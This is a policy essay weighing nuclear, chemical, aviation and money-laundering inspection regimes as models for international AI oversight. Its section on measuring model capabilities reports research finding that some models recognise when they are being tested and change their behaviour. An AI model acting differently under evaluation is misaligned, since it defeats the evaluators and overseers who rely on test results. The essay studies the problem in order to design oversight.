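Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, says that governments without major AI laboratories are already building AI into public services and critical infrastructure with no say over how developers build or release it. By 23 November 2026, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed its declaration in favour of negotiating a UN convention, Biometric Update reports. Sam Altman told the UN Security Council in September that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". According to IPS Journal, the only speakers from the Global South at that meeting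 were representatives of member states.

An intergovernmental body could give all its members the same findings at the same time. A small country would not have to rely on an ally's goodwill, as Britain did in September, or wait for the company to contact it. Australia waited even though it is rich and a close American ally. A poorer government with a smaller security staff might never hear of an intrusion, or hear of it only from the newspapers.

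It is less obvious that these countries need their own inspectors. If the European AI Office or an evaluator such as METR published its findings in full, Kenya could read them for free. Many findings would be too sensitive to publish, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a computer system would also help criminals. But an international body would face the same problem, and its most powerful members might well insist that it share such details with only a few governments.

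Many governments would also struggle to use what they received. IPS Journal notes that only a few countries have an AI ministry, and that these ministries cannot investigate or punish companies. The Basel Committee, which coordinates banking supervision, works because its members send officials with roughly the same responsibilities. Some countries would have to create such a post before they could send an official to an AI body.

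Countries that borrow from the World Bank already take part in writing standards. In June, they sent 29 of the 42 national delegations at a meeting of the International Telecommunication Union's security standards group. These standards can specify what records an AI agent must keep, but the group can't send anyone to check whether OpenAI keeps them.

Countries without leading developers also do not all want the same thing from monitoring. Sinha, writing from India, observes that every tool Amodei proposes for slowing China would slow other countries too. India might welcome full access to incident reports but vote against a limit on training compute, because it hopes to have a frontier company of its own.

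## How does nuclear inspection work, and how much of it carries over to AI?

The usual model for an international AI inspectorate is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments founded in 1957. Its inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material from civil plants to weapons, through a system of accounting and inspection called safeguards.

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI made the comparison with nuclear inspection famous. Their *Governance of superintelligence* (22 May 2023) said the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful future systems. The authority they proposed would inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. It would cover only projects above a threshold of capability or computing power, and individual countries would decide questions such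 as what an AI may say.

Three weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one, according to a United Nations transcript. He liked the IAEA's technical expertise and its regulatory functions, "even if limited". In July, he told the Security Council that the UN's civil aviation organisation and its climate panel were also possible models, according to the UN text of the speech. Guterres had therefore not settled on an inspectorate, since the climate panel reviews research and does not carry out inspections.

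OpenAI has proposed an authority that could restrict the deployment of a model, which goes well beyond what the IAEA can do. The IAEA cannot close a reactor or forbid a state from enriching uranium. National regulators license the plants, and the agency checks the material inside them. The authority OpenAI proposes would be closer to an international licensing office.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, describes a more modest body in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*. He says its two essential features are access to the largest data centres and a reputation for neutral fact-finding. Such a body would be much closer to the real IAEA.

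### Safeguards step by step

Suppose a country without nuclear weapons has a plant that makes reactor fuel from plutonium. The checks on it work roughly as follows:

1. The country joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty obliges members without nuclear weapons to place all their civil nuclear material under safeguards.
2. It signs a safeguards agreement with the agency. In June 2025, 191 states had some kind of safeguards agreement in force, according to the IAEA.
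3. The plant's operator measures and records its plutonium. A national authority collects these records and reports to the agency.
4. Inspectors compare the building with the design that the state submitted, in case someone has added a hidden pipe or room. They then check the books and measure some of the material themselves.
5. They leave cameras and seals behind, as NTI's *Treaty verification understanding IAEA safeguards* describes. A broken seal shows that someone may have opened a container between visits.
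6. They wipe surfaces with cloths and send these to laboratories, which can identify microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. A particle of highly enriched uranium in a plant that supposedly makes only low-enriched fuel needs explaining.
7. If the country has also accepted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that widens access, inspectors can visit places where it has declared no nuclear material. They normally give 24 hours' notice, and sometimes only two.
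8. Each year the agency draws a conclusion about the country. Without the Additional Protocol, it can conclude only that the declared material remained in peaceful use. With it, the agency may be able to say the same of all nuclear material in the country.
9. If inspectors find a breach, the director general reports it to the agency's Board of Governors, which represents 35 states. The Board can refer the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

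The agency no longer draws a conclusion for states that still have an old type of agreement designed for countries with very little nuclear material, because that agreement limits what inspectors can check.

Under this system, a plant operator in Canada answers to the Canadian regulator, and Canada answers to the IAEA. In the European Union, operators also answer directly to an international body. The Euratom treaty of 1957 requires them to declare their plants' designs, keep accounts and report to the European Commission. If an operator refuses to admit inspectors, the Commission can ask the EU's Court of Justice for an order. The Commission can also take away a company's nuclear material or put the company under outside administration, as it did with a German fuel manufacturer in 1990.

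Euratom is therefore the better precedent for anyone who wants to monitor AI companies themselves. If Acme, the invented AI company from earlier, broke a rule, a body like Euratom could punish Acme, while a body like the IAEA would have to take the matter up with Acme's government. But Euratom's members had agreed to common laws and a common court, which the United States and China do not have.

The IAEA does all this with a modest staff and budget. It reports that in 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. It employs around 2,500 people, several hundred of them on safeguards, and its regular safeguards budget is about €150 million a year, roughly a quarter of Meta's daily revenue. An AI inspectorate would have fewer sites to visit, but it would have to compete with AI companies for staff and pay them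 more than any UN body now does.

### Half a kilogram of plutonium

The agency's accounting resembles checking a bank statement. Suppose the fuel plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 15 kg. It should have 105 kg left. At the end of the year the staff measure everything and find 104.5 kg:

unaccounted for = opening stock + received − shipped − closing stock

= 100 + 20 − 15 − 104.5 = 0.5 kg

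A half-kilogram gap can arise without theft, because plutonium sticks to pipes and filters and every measurement has some error. The agency compares the gap with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, which is 8 kg for plutonium. The same gap every year would reach 8 kg after 16 years, so inspectors also watch the running total. Random errors tend to cancel out over time, so a total that keeps growing can be a sign of steady theft.

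The usefulness of this method depends on the measurement error. Let σ be the standard deviation of the amount unaccounted for when nobody has taken anything. If inspectors accept a false alarm 5% of the time and want a 95% chance of noticing a theft, the smallest theft they can reliably notice is about

3.3 × σ

Inspectors can detect 8 kg of missing plutonium, the significant quantity, only if the measurement uncertainty (σ) is no more than about 2.4 kg. If σ is 1% of the plutonium passing through a plant, the method works for plants that handle up to about 240 kg a year. The largest plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel are designed to handle about 8,000 kg a year, so σ would be 80 kg, ten times the significant quantity. At such plants, inspectors have to draw up balances more often and rely heavily on cameras, seals and their own presence.

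Even nuclear inspectors, who can weigh the material they track, cannot prove from records alone that none is missing. They gain confidence by comparing several imperfect sources.

### What inspectors missed, and what governments did with the rest

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) started slowly. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, according to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force 13 years after the agency's founding, and for two decades after that inspectors mostly checked what states had declared.

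| Case | Did inspectors detect the problem? | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, before 1991 | No | Inspectors uncovered a secret weapons programme after the Gulf War and dismantled it under Security Council orders |
| North Korea, from 1992 | Yes, soon after inspections began | A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production in 1994; it left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 |
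| Libya, before 2003 | No | It gave up its programme after secret talks with the United States and Britain |
| Iran, before 2002 | No; an exile group revealed secret sites | UN sanctions from 2006, then a deal in 2015 |
| Iran, from 2019 | Yes; inspectors reported its growing stock of enriched uranium | Talks failed, Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in 2025, and inspectors lost access to them |

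Inspectors' worst failure of detection was in Iraq. They had regularly visited the country's main nuclear research centre and found its declared material in order, while Iraq worked on enriching uranium at other sites and in other buildings at the same centre. In response, the agency began taking environmental samples, and in 1997 its Board approved the Additional Protocol. But the states of most concern can decline the protocol, as Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*.

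The new methods worked in North Korea. Samples taken in 1992 indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The IAEA's Board referred the case to the Security Council in 1993, but the Council imposed no sanctions. The NPT allows a state to leave with 90 days' notice, and North Korea used this provision in 2003. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists readiness to return to North Korea among the agency's priorities.

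The case of Iran was still open in late 2026. In June 2025, after years of unanswered questions, the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, according to the U.S. government's *U.S. Statement* (2025). Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June. Inspectors were due to visit it the next day, but Israel attacked Iran that day. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that inspectors have never seen the plant and don't know exactly where it is. The agency estimated that Iran then held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. That is enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, based on the agency's definition of a significant quantity as 25 kg of uranium-235.

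The agency aims to detect the diversion of one such quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, as it reminded Iran in a July 2025 letter (IAEA, 2025). By November 2025, inspectors had returned to many undamaged sites but not to the bombed ones, according to an IAEA (2025) statement. A second war began in February 2026. On 19 November 2026, 17 months after the first attacks, Western governments were still pressing for access to the sites bombed in 2025 (Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*). Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the Board referred Iran to the Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years. It also reports that the agency can't rule out diversion, though this doesn't prove that Iran has diverted anything.

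Observers disagree about how well this system has worked. Watson considers it a failure (*IAEA AI model has already failed*). Afina and Lewis (2023), in the Chatham House commentary *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, reject the comparison with AI but call the agency's safeguards extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq. Belfield thinks most assessments are favourable. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds if one judges the inspectors separately from the governments they report to. The inspectors failed badly in Iraq and then improved. In North Korea, and in Iran after 2019, they did their job, and governments then had to decide what to do.

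Better technology would not have solved that second problem. Brundage, writing during the bombing of Iran, observed that nobody really doubted the agency's main findings. An AI agency could likewise establish that a country had broken an agreement without changing the country's behavior.

### Chips can be counted, but models can be copied

Supporters of the nuclear analogy point to how few companies supply AI hardware. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the goods on the nuclear export control lists, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. Brundage makes a similar point by comparing a single leading chipmaker with nine nuclear powers, but this is weaker evidence than Belfield's figures because it compares a supplier with its customers.

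Counting chips is also easier than weighing plutonium. If a data centre starts with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000 and ships out 15,000, it should have 105,000. If inspectors find 104,500, then 500 chips are missing, whereas plutonium that seems to be missing may be stuck in a plant's pipes. Suppose each chip can do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together, the missing chips would need about 19 months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the European Union's threshold for its strictest duties. An inspectorate could use such estimates to decide how many missing chips should worry it, but it would have to lower that number every few months as chips and training methods improved, which has not been necessary with the significant quantity of plutonium.

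AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no input as easy to control as plutonium or enriched uranium. Smugglers have taken advanced Nvidia chips into China despite export controls, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. The last two points are more serious objections than the smuggling, because a black-market network also sold uranium centrifuges to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Belfield accepts that his scheme would be much less attractive if computing power stopped driving progress, or if developers could spread training across many small sites.

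The analogy is much weaker for the finished model. A plant that ships 15 kg of plutonium has 15 kg less, but Acme still has its model after someone copies it, so its accounts still balance after a theft. Afina and Lewis note that nuclear materials leave traces that inspectors can find, whereas software can spread without leaving any. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) contrasts this with moving reactors, fuel and centrifuges across borders, which intelligence agencies can notice fairly easily. Users can also cheaply remove the safeguards from an openly released model.

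Belfield replies that inspectors should watch training, which is much harder to hide, just as the IAEA watches enrichment. This is a good answer to fears of secret training runs, but it does not help with a stolen model, because the thief does not need to train it again.

### Measuring what a model can do

Even with the right model in front of them, AI inspectors would have trouble measuring what it can do. The IAEA can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. The 2015 deal with Iran set a limit of 3.67%, a bomb needs about 90%, and a sample gives the same reading whether or not an inspector is watching. Rost argues that AI abilities have no equivalent measure. A test can show that a model can attack a power station, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that it can't. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, with up to 80% accuracy in the research he cites, and change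 their behaviour.

Rost adds that an inspector can count centrifuges without being as clever as the people who built them, whereas assessing a model may require an evaluator whose expertise in the field matches the model's. An international agency therefore could not offer the kind of assurance about models that the IAEA offers about uranium. National evaluators face the same difficulty, so it is not an argument for leaving the work to them.

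There is also no clear line between peaceful and dangerous AI models. Klyman and Piliero say that nuclear technology has such a line, since a country can run reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium. They overstate the contrast a little, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material and some countries separate plutonium for civil use. Still, an inspector who finds 90% enriched uranium in a power company's store knows that something is wrong, but can't conclude the same from finding a model that is good at chemistry, because it may help with medicines as readily as with poisons.

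Brundage accepts much of this and calls it the "last mile" problem. Inspectors could probably keep track of the ten largest data centres, but not the largest thousand, and they might not notice that a company had switched off an important safety feature because it slowed down research. Governments may also have less time to respond. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, but Brundage thinks a dangerous change in AI could take months or only minutes, and that nobody knows yet. He suggests using AI auditors to keep up, though inspectors would first have to establish that those auditors were trustworthy.

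### Private developers and an unproven danger

Companies do most frontier AI development, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons. But private ownership alone doesn't prevent inspection, since private companies run many of the reactors that the IAEA inspects.

Trade secrets don't prevent inspection either. In 1983, countries with an interest in centrifuge enrichment agreed to let inspectors into the centrifuge halls at short notice, but only a limited number of times a year and under rules that protected the design. An AI company could accept something similar. Expertise is a harder problem. In the 1950s the leading governments had their own nuclear scientists, while most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that an inspector would visit.

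Another difference is that when governments created the IAEA, 12 years after Hiroshima, nobody doubted what a nuclear weapon could do. Stewart (2023) argues in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* that states will act together only once they agree on what the threat is and that it is credible. In 2023, Afina and Lewis saw no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk.

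Belfield answers that testing models will supply the evidence. Some has emerged since, including the break-ins of 2026, but experts still disagree about what the break-ins show. Even in the nuclear case, agreement on the danger didn't quickly produce a treaty. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, the Soviet Union rejected the plan, and the NPT didn't come into force until 1970. Stewart's argument is therefore a good reason to expect a long wait for a treaty, but not to delay developing the tools it would need.

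### Which tools would work

Most of this debate treats the agency as a single thing to copy or reject. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, instead goes through 24 of its tools and asks whether each could work for AI. She takes no side on whether the world needs an agency, and discusses three tools in detail:

- The agency's database of public sources automatically collects news, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day, and analysts check the entries. Krawec rates an AI version as highly feasible, because researchers could build one without anyone's permission.
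- Under a voluntary reporting scheme, states tell the agency more than they have to, such as details of their trade in uranium ore. Krawec rates an AI version, with companies disclosing incidents and audits, as moderately feasible.
- Plants must submit an itemised list of their nuclear material. Data centres could submit confidential lists of their chips and other hardware, but Krawec rates this as hard to achieve for now, because no body has the power to demand them.

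These ratings cover how easy each tool would be to introduce, not how much it would reveal. The public database would be the easiest to build, but it would not uncover a test that Acme had secretly skipped. The hardware list would be the hardest to obtain, but it would give inspectors something to count. The IAEA gets much of its confidence from comparing what states report, what inspectors find and what others publish, so the database would be much less useful on its own.

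Taken one by one, the agency's main tools fare very differently:

| IAEA tool | AI equivalent | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Records passed on by a national authority | Lists of chips and large training runs | Yes |
| Material accounting | Counting chips | Yes for chips, no for models |
| Checking a plant against its design | Checking a data centre against its plans | Yes |
| Seals and cameras | Seals and cameras around servers | Partly; they would show tampering with hardware but not what a program does |
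| Environmental samples | None for a copied model | No |
| Visits to undeclared places | Visits to suspected data centres | Yes, if the state agrees |
| Significant quantity | A fixed threshold for a dangerous model | No |
| Emergency centre that relays warnings between states | An office for AI incidents | Yes |
| Referral to the Security Council | The same, or a new council | Yes, along with the risk of a veto |

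An agency using only the nuclear inspection tools that carry over to AI could certify that a country's declared chips were where they should be, but not that the country had no dangerous model. How much more inspectors could learn from the chips themselves is a technical question that can't be settled by studying nuclear inspections.

Nuclear inspection also has a political problem that better tools would not fix. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France are exempt from the full inspections that other NPT members must accept. The agency applies safeguards there only under "voluntary offer agreements" (Energy Jobline, 2025), and each country chooses which civil plants to offer. Many other countries resent this, and India, which never joined the NPT, has long called the treaty discriminatory.

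The exemption was tolerable in a treaty meant to stop other countries from getting the bomb. A similar exemption for frontier AI would cover the two countries where most of the work takes place. Belfield proposes a bargain like the one in the NPT, in which states would get advanced chips only if they accepted inspection. That might persuade countries that have to import chips, perhaps including China, but it gives the United States, which controls much of the supply, far less reason to let inspectors in.

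## What do the chemical weapons, aviation and money-laundering regimes offer as models?

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors visit private plants in the United States and China under the same rules as plants in Belgium or Brazil. No country has an exemption like the one the five nuclear powers have. The ban on biological weapons has no inspectors. The regimes for aviation safety and money laundering leave the oversight of companies to national regulators and check those regulators.

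### Inspectors in private chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and has 193 members. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, checks that they comply. The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how useful they are for weapons. Schedule 1 includes nerve agents such as sarin, which have almost no other use. Schedule 2 contains mainly weapon ingredients that industry uses in modest amounts. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Inspectors can also visit plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons.

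A company that handles enough of these chemicals declares its plant to a national authority, and its government passes the declaration to the OPCW every year. When the OPCW picks a plant to inspect, it gives the government at least 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 plant, or 120 hours for a Schedule 3 or ordinary plant. Inspectors tour the site, compare it with the declaration, and may take samples to check that nobody is making a Schedule 1 chemical. At an ordinary plant, they must finish within 24 hours.

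OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025. Of these, 130 were at ordinary plants, 49 at Schedule 2 plants, 11 at Schedule 1 facilities and 10 at Schedule 3 plants. The organisation planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but the director-general warned in March that travel costs and poor security might prevent it from completing the 2026 plan. TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* reports that members were considering changes to the 2027 programme in November. Members have declared roughly 5,000 plants that inspectors may visit, so at 200 inspections a year the average plant would wait 25 years between visits. An AI inspectorate would have only ten or so frontier companies to cover, so it could visit each one every month.

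The chemical weapons regime's greatest success is the destruction of declared weapons. Inspectors verified the elimination of more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of its declared stockpile in July 2023. It is harder to judge whether the industry inspections work. No routine visit to a commercial plant is publicly known to have uncovered a weapons programme, perhaps because the visits deter cheating or because governments that cheat use other sites.

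### How chemical companies protect their secrets

Chemical companies, like AI companies, have trade secrets to protect. The convention protects them through managed access, which it sets out in most detail for inspections of suspected violators. The government under inspection may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and let inspectors choose rooms at random instead of seeing all of them. It can also restrict sample analysis to checking for particular banned chemicals, so that inspectors learn nothing else about what the plant makes. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in some other way about whatever it hides.

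Chemical companies helped design the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and governments tested them at working plants in the late 1980s. Companies had a commercial reason to accept inspection, because the convention restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries outside it. The American chemical industry lobbied the Senate to ratify the convention in 1997, partly to avoid losing foreign customers.

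But in a 1998 law, Congress allowed the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from taking samples out of the country for analysis. An AI treaty would probably face the same demands in Washington.

Inspectors also have to protect what they learn. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the OPCW blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails and at least one advanced malware campaign. An agency that held details of unreleased AI models would be an even more attractive target.

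### The inspections that nobody requests

Any member can ask the OPCW to carry out a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The suspected country gets as little as 12 hours' notice and has no right to refuse, although it can use managed access. The OPCW's Executive Council of 41 states can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

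In the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 28 years, no member requested a challenge inspection, even though the United States publicly accused several members of cheating. An accuser may have to reveal its intelligence sources and may face a request in return, and if the inspectors find nothing, the suspect looks innocent. The power to request an inspection may still deter some cheating, but the longer it goes unused, the more hostile the first request will seem. An AI agreement would do better to choose sites at random, or to require a visit after certain events, such as a serious incident, so that no government has to make an accusation.

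The OPCW can't fill the gap itself. Its director-general told members that his staff have "no authority to act on [their] own initiative" on allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan. In Ukraine, the organisation has confirmed that samples from the battlefield contained a riot control agent, but it would need a decision by its members before it could identify who used it. Britain was still asking them for that decision in November 2026, in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

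Syria shows how much inspectors depend on the government they are inspecting. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared an arsenal. The OPCW soon found gaps in the declaration. By March 2026 it had resolved only 7 of the 26 issues it had raised since 2014. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but inspectors made real progress only after President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. In August 2026 they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that his government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Members have since restored Syria's rights, which Britain welcomed in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

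Evidence can disappear even when the government is cooperating. In August 2025 the OPCW learned of 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. It asked the Syrian authorities to leave them in place, and it delayed its visit until the area was safe. When inspectors arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Officials said a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them a month earlier. An AI developer could delete a model and its logs much faster than a scrapyard can destroy cylinders.

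### Auditing aviation authorities

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum safety standards for air travel. Its auditors check whether each country's aviation authority can enforce them. They ask hundreds of standard questions, such as whether the authority has enough qualified inspectors and whether it checks an airline before letting it fly. The country's score is

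satisfactory answers ÷ questions that apply × 100

If 600 questions apply to a country and the auditors are satisfied on 420 of them, the country scores 70%, close to the recent world average. Because every question counts equally, an authority could score well and still neglect something essential. ICAO therefore publishes a separate warning, called a significant safety concern, if, for example, an authority lets airlines operate without meeting the minimum standards.

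ICAO can't ground an airline, but other countries can keep the airline's planes out. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration assesses for itself whether foreign authorities meet ICAO standards and can bar airlines from countries whose authorities don't. China and the European Union have related policies.

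Thailand went through this process. In 2015 ICAO auditors found that its authority had certified airlines without checking them properly. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and in December the FAA downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which prevented its airlines from starting new services to the United States. Thailand created a new regulator and made its airlines apply for their certificates again. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, but that was not enough for the FAA, which restored Thailand's rating only in 2025.

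Poorer countries can also get help. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained its officials on site.

Trager and colleagues point out that airliner accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, despite an enormous increase in passengers. This is weak evidence that the audits work, because engines, radar and pilot training also improved, and ICAO did not make its audits compulsory until 1999, 55 years after governments agreed to create it. Thailand's reforms are better evidence because they followed directly from a bad audit result.

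The Boeing 737 MAX is the most relevant case for AI, because the regulator that failed was the one responsible for a leading manufacturer. The FAA had let Boeing's employees do much of the plane's certification. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. ICAO's audits examine an authority's powers, staff and procedures, so they were not designed to catch a flaw in one aircraft's software. After the second crash, China was the first to ground the plane and the United States was among the last. Other countries could protect themselves without waiting for ICAO or the FAA because they controlled their own airspace, but no country has the same control over an AI model that people can download.

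### Listing countries that fail to stop money laundering

The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989, without a treaty. It has about 40 members, and more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its standards on money laundering and terrorist financing. Officials from several countries check another country's laws against 40 recommendations and visit it to judge whether it achieves 11 outcomes, such as prosecuting money launderers. The FATF can put countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list" or, in the worst cases, on a "black list", and it calls on other governments to take measures against blacklisted countries.

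South Africa took four years to get from a bad evaluation to a clean record:

- In October 2021 evaluators reported that it fell short on 20 of the 40 recommendations and performed poorly on all 11 outcomes.
- It had about a year to improve, and in December 2022 it enacted two new laws.
- In February 2023 the FATF put it on the grey list anyway, with 22 tasks to complete. They included investigating and prosecuting more cases of complex money laundering.
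- In June 2025 the FATF concluded that South Africa had substantially completed the tasks, and it sent a team to check.
- In October 2025 it took the country off the list.

The grey list carries no formal sanctions, but banks become more cautious about dealing with listed countries. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, estimates that inflows of foreign capital fall by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country is listed. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse finds that listed countries were quicker to make financing terrorism a crime in line with FATF standards.

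It is less clear that listing changes what banks and police do. Trager and colleagues cite the FATF's figure that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but they concede that actual money laundering is hard to measure. The FATF found in 2022 that nearly all the countries it had assessed still did poorly at preventing money laundering in the private sector.

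The best test of compliance with the money-laundering rules was independent of official evaluations. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman used false identities to email thousands of firms in more than 180 countries that set up companies for clients. Many were willing to create a company without the proof of identity that international standards require. Firms in tax havens, which had been under heavy pressure to reform, obeyed the rule more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. The pressure on the havens seems to have changed how firms there behaved, while rich countries had less to fear from a poor evaluation.

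The United States has never been on the grey list, although in 2016 evaluators gave it the lowest mark for its ability to find out who really owns a company. Congress passed a law in 2021 to fix this, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. A small country that did this would have had to worry about how foreign banks would react. The United States has less reason to worry because foreign banks can hardly do without the dollar.

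### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. A country that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where five states have a veto. Members have promised to exchange yearly reports on subjects such as their high-security laboratories, but many do not send them and nobody verifies those that arrive.

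The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and, while belonging to it, secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, many at institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The truth came out mainly through a defector in 1989 and President Boris Yeltsin's admission in 1992.

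Governments then spent more than six years negotiating a protocol with declarations, visits and investigations. The United States rejected it in July 2001. American officials argued that the visits would not catch determined cheats but would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. Weeks later *The New York Times* revealed secret American biodefence projects, including a small germ factory built from commercial equipment. Other countries had objections too, and several wanted looser controls on exports, so the talks might have failed even with American support.

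The American argument was partly right. The same fermenter can make vaccines or anthrax, and staff can clean it before inspectors arrive. But a programme as large as the Soviet one needed factories and thousands of staff, which inspectors would have had a better chance of finding. Frontier AI is similar, because data centres are much harder to hide than copied models.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

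Trager and colleagues propose to apply the aviation and finance model to AI. An International AI Organization would certify countries, and its members would trade freely in AI only with other certified countries. The scheme would work as follows:

1. Each government licenses frontier developers, their models and large data centres. The proposal suggests covering models above 10²⁴ FLOP and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer.
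2. The organisation checks whether the country's law meets the international standard and whether its regulator is able to enforce it.
3. If the country passes, it gets a certificate. If it fails, members stop importing products that rely on AI from that country.
4. Members can also refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to it.
5. In the strictest version, a country has to write these trade restrictions into its own law before it can get a certificate.

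The last step makes punishment automatic unless members act together to prevent it. This addresses a familiar weakness of treaties, that every member would rather leave punishing a violator to someone else.

Under this scheme, international officials examine the national regulator and never need to enter Acme's offices. The regulator acts as a "firewall" between Acme's secrets and foreign governments. A small country without the necessary experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies. The argument for the firewall is sound, although two of the proposal's twelve co-authors worked for Microsoft, which would benefit from keeping foreign inspectors out. The United States would be much more likely to let foreigners read its regulator's procedures than to let them study an unreleased model.

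The firewall also has a drawback, because it would keep Chinese officials from checking for themselves whether the American regulator had done its job, and vice versa. The certifiers would depend on that regulator's evidence, which is currently limited. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on companies' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical way to check them. Trager and colleagues also acknowledge that the organisation might need secret technical knowledge to write good standards. They suggest confidential briefings like those that intelligence services give the nuclear agency, but expect governments to withhold some information.

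Import bans would also do little against open-weight models, which people could still download. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that if governments restrict access to models without offering an alternative, users will turn to unsupervised providers and copies. By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models. A ban would work better against companies that sell AI openly to businesses, since their customers would have to obey the law.

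### If the largest supplier fails

Ho and colleagues say persuading states to take part is one of the main difficulties for any such organisation. The threat of exclusion from AI trade would probably persuade most countries. Suppose strict regulation would cost a small country $0.5 billion a year, and exclusion would cost it $3 billion. The country will regulate, and the other members lose little by making the threat.

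Now suppose the United States fails. To use invented figures, exclusion might cost American companies $100 billion a year and other countries $300 billion, because their banks, hospitals and software firms depend on American models and computing. Gomes cites a 2024 count of the regions where public cloud providers rent out AI chips, which found 49 in the United States and China and only 52 in the rest of the world. A threat that hurts the members three times as much as the violator isn't very believable.

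The other members have some leverage. American developers rely on chips from Taiwan, whose factories rely on machines from ASML, a Dutch company. But Taiwan and the Netherlands rely on the United States for their defence, so they are unlikely to lead a boycott. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a key market could set off a cascade that weakens or ends the strict version of their scheme.

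A certification scheme would therefore work best if the United States helped create it. It could then spread American rules to other countries and give Congress a reason to keep them, but it could not force rules on an American government that opposed them.

### What the successful regimes have in common

The aviation and money-laundering regimes change countries' behaviour because a bad result costs a country money even without a Security Council vote. Each government can limit flights on its own, and each bank can turn away a risky customer. The chemical regime's trade rules helped persuade countries to join, but a member that cheats faces mostly political penalties.

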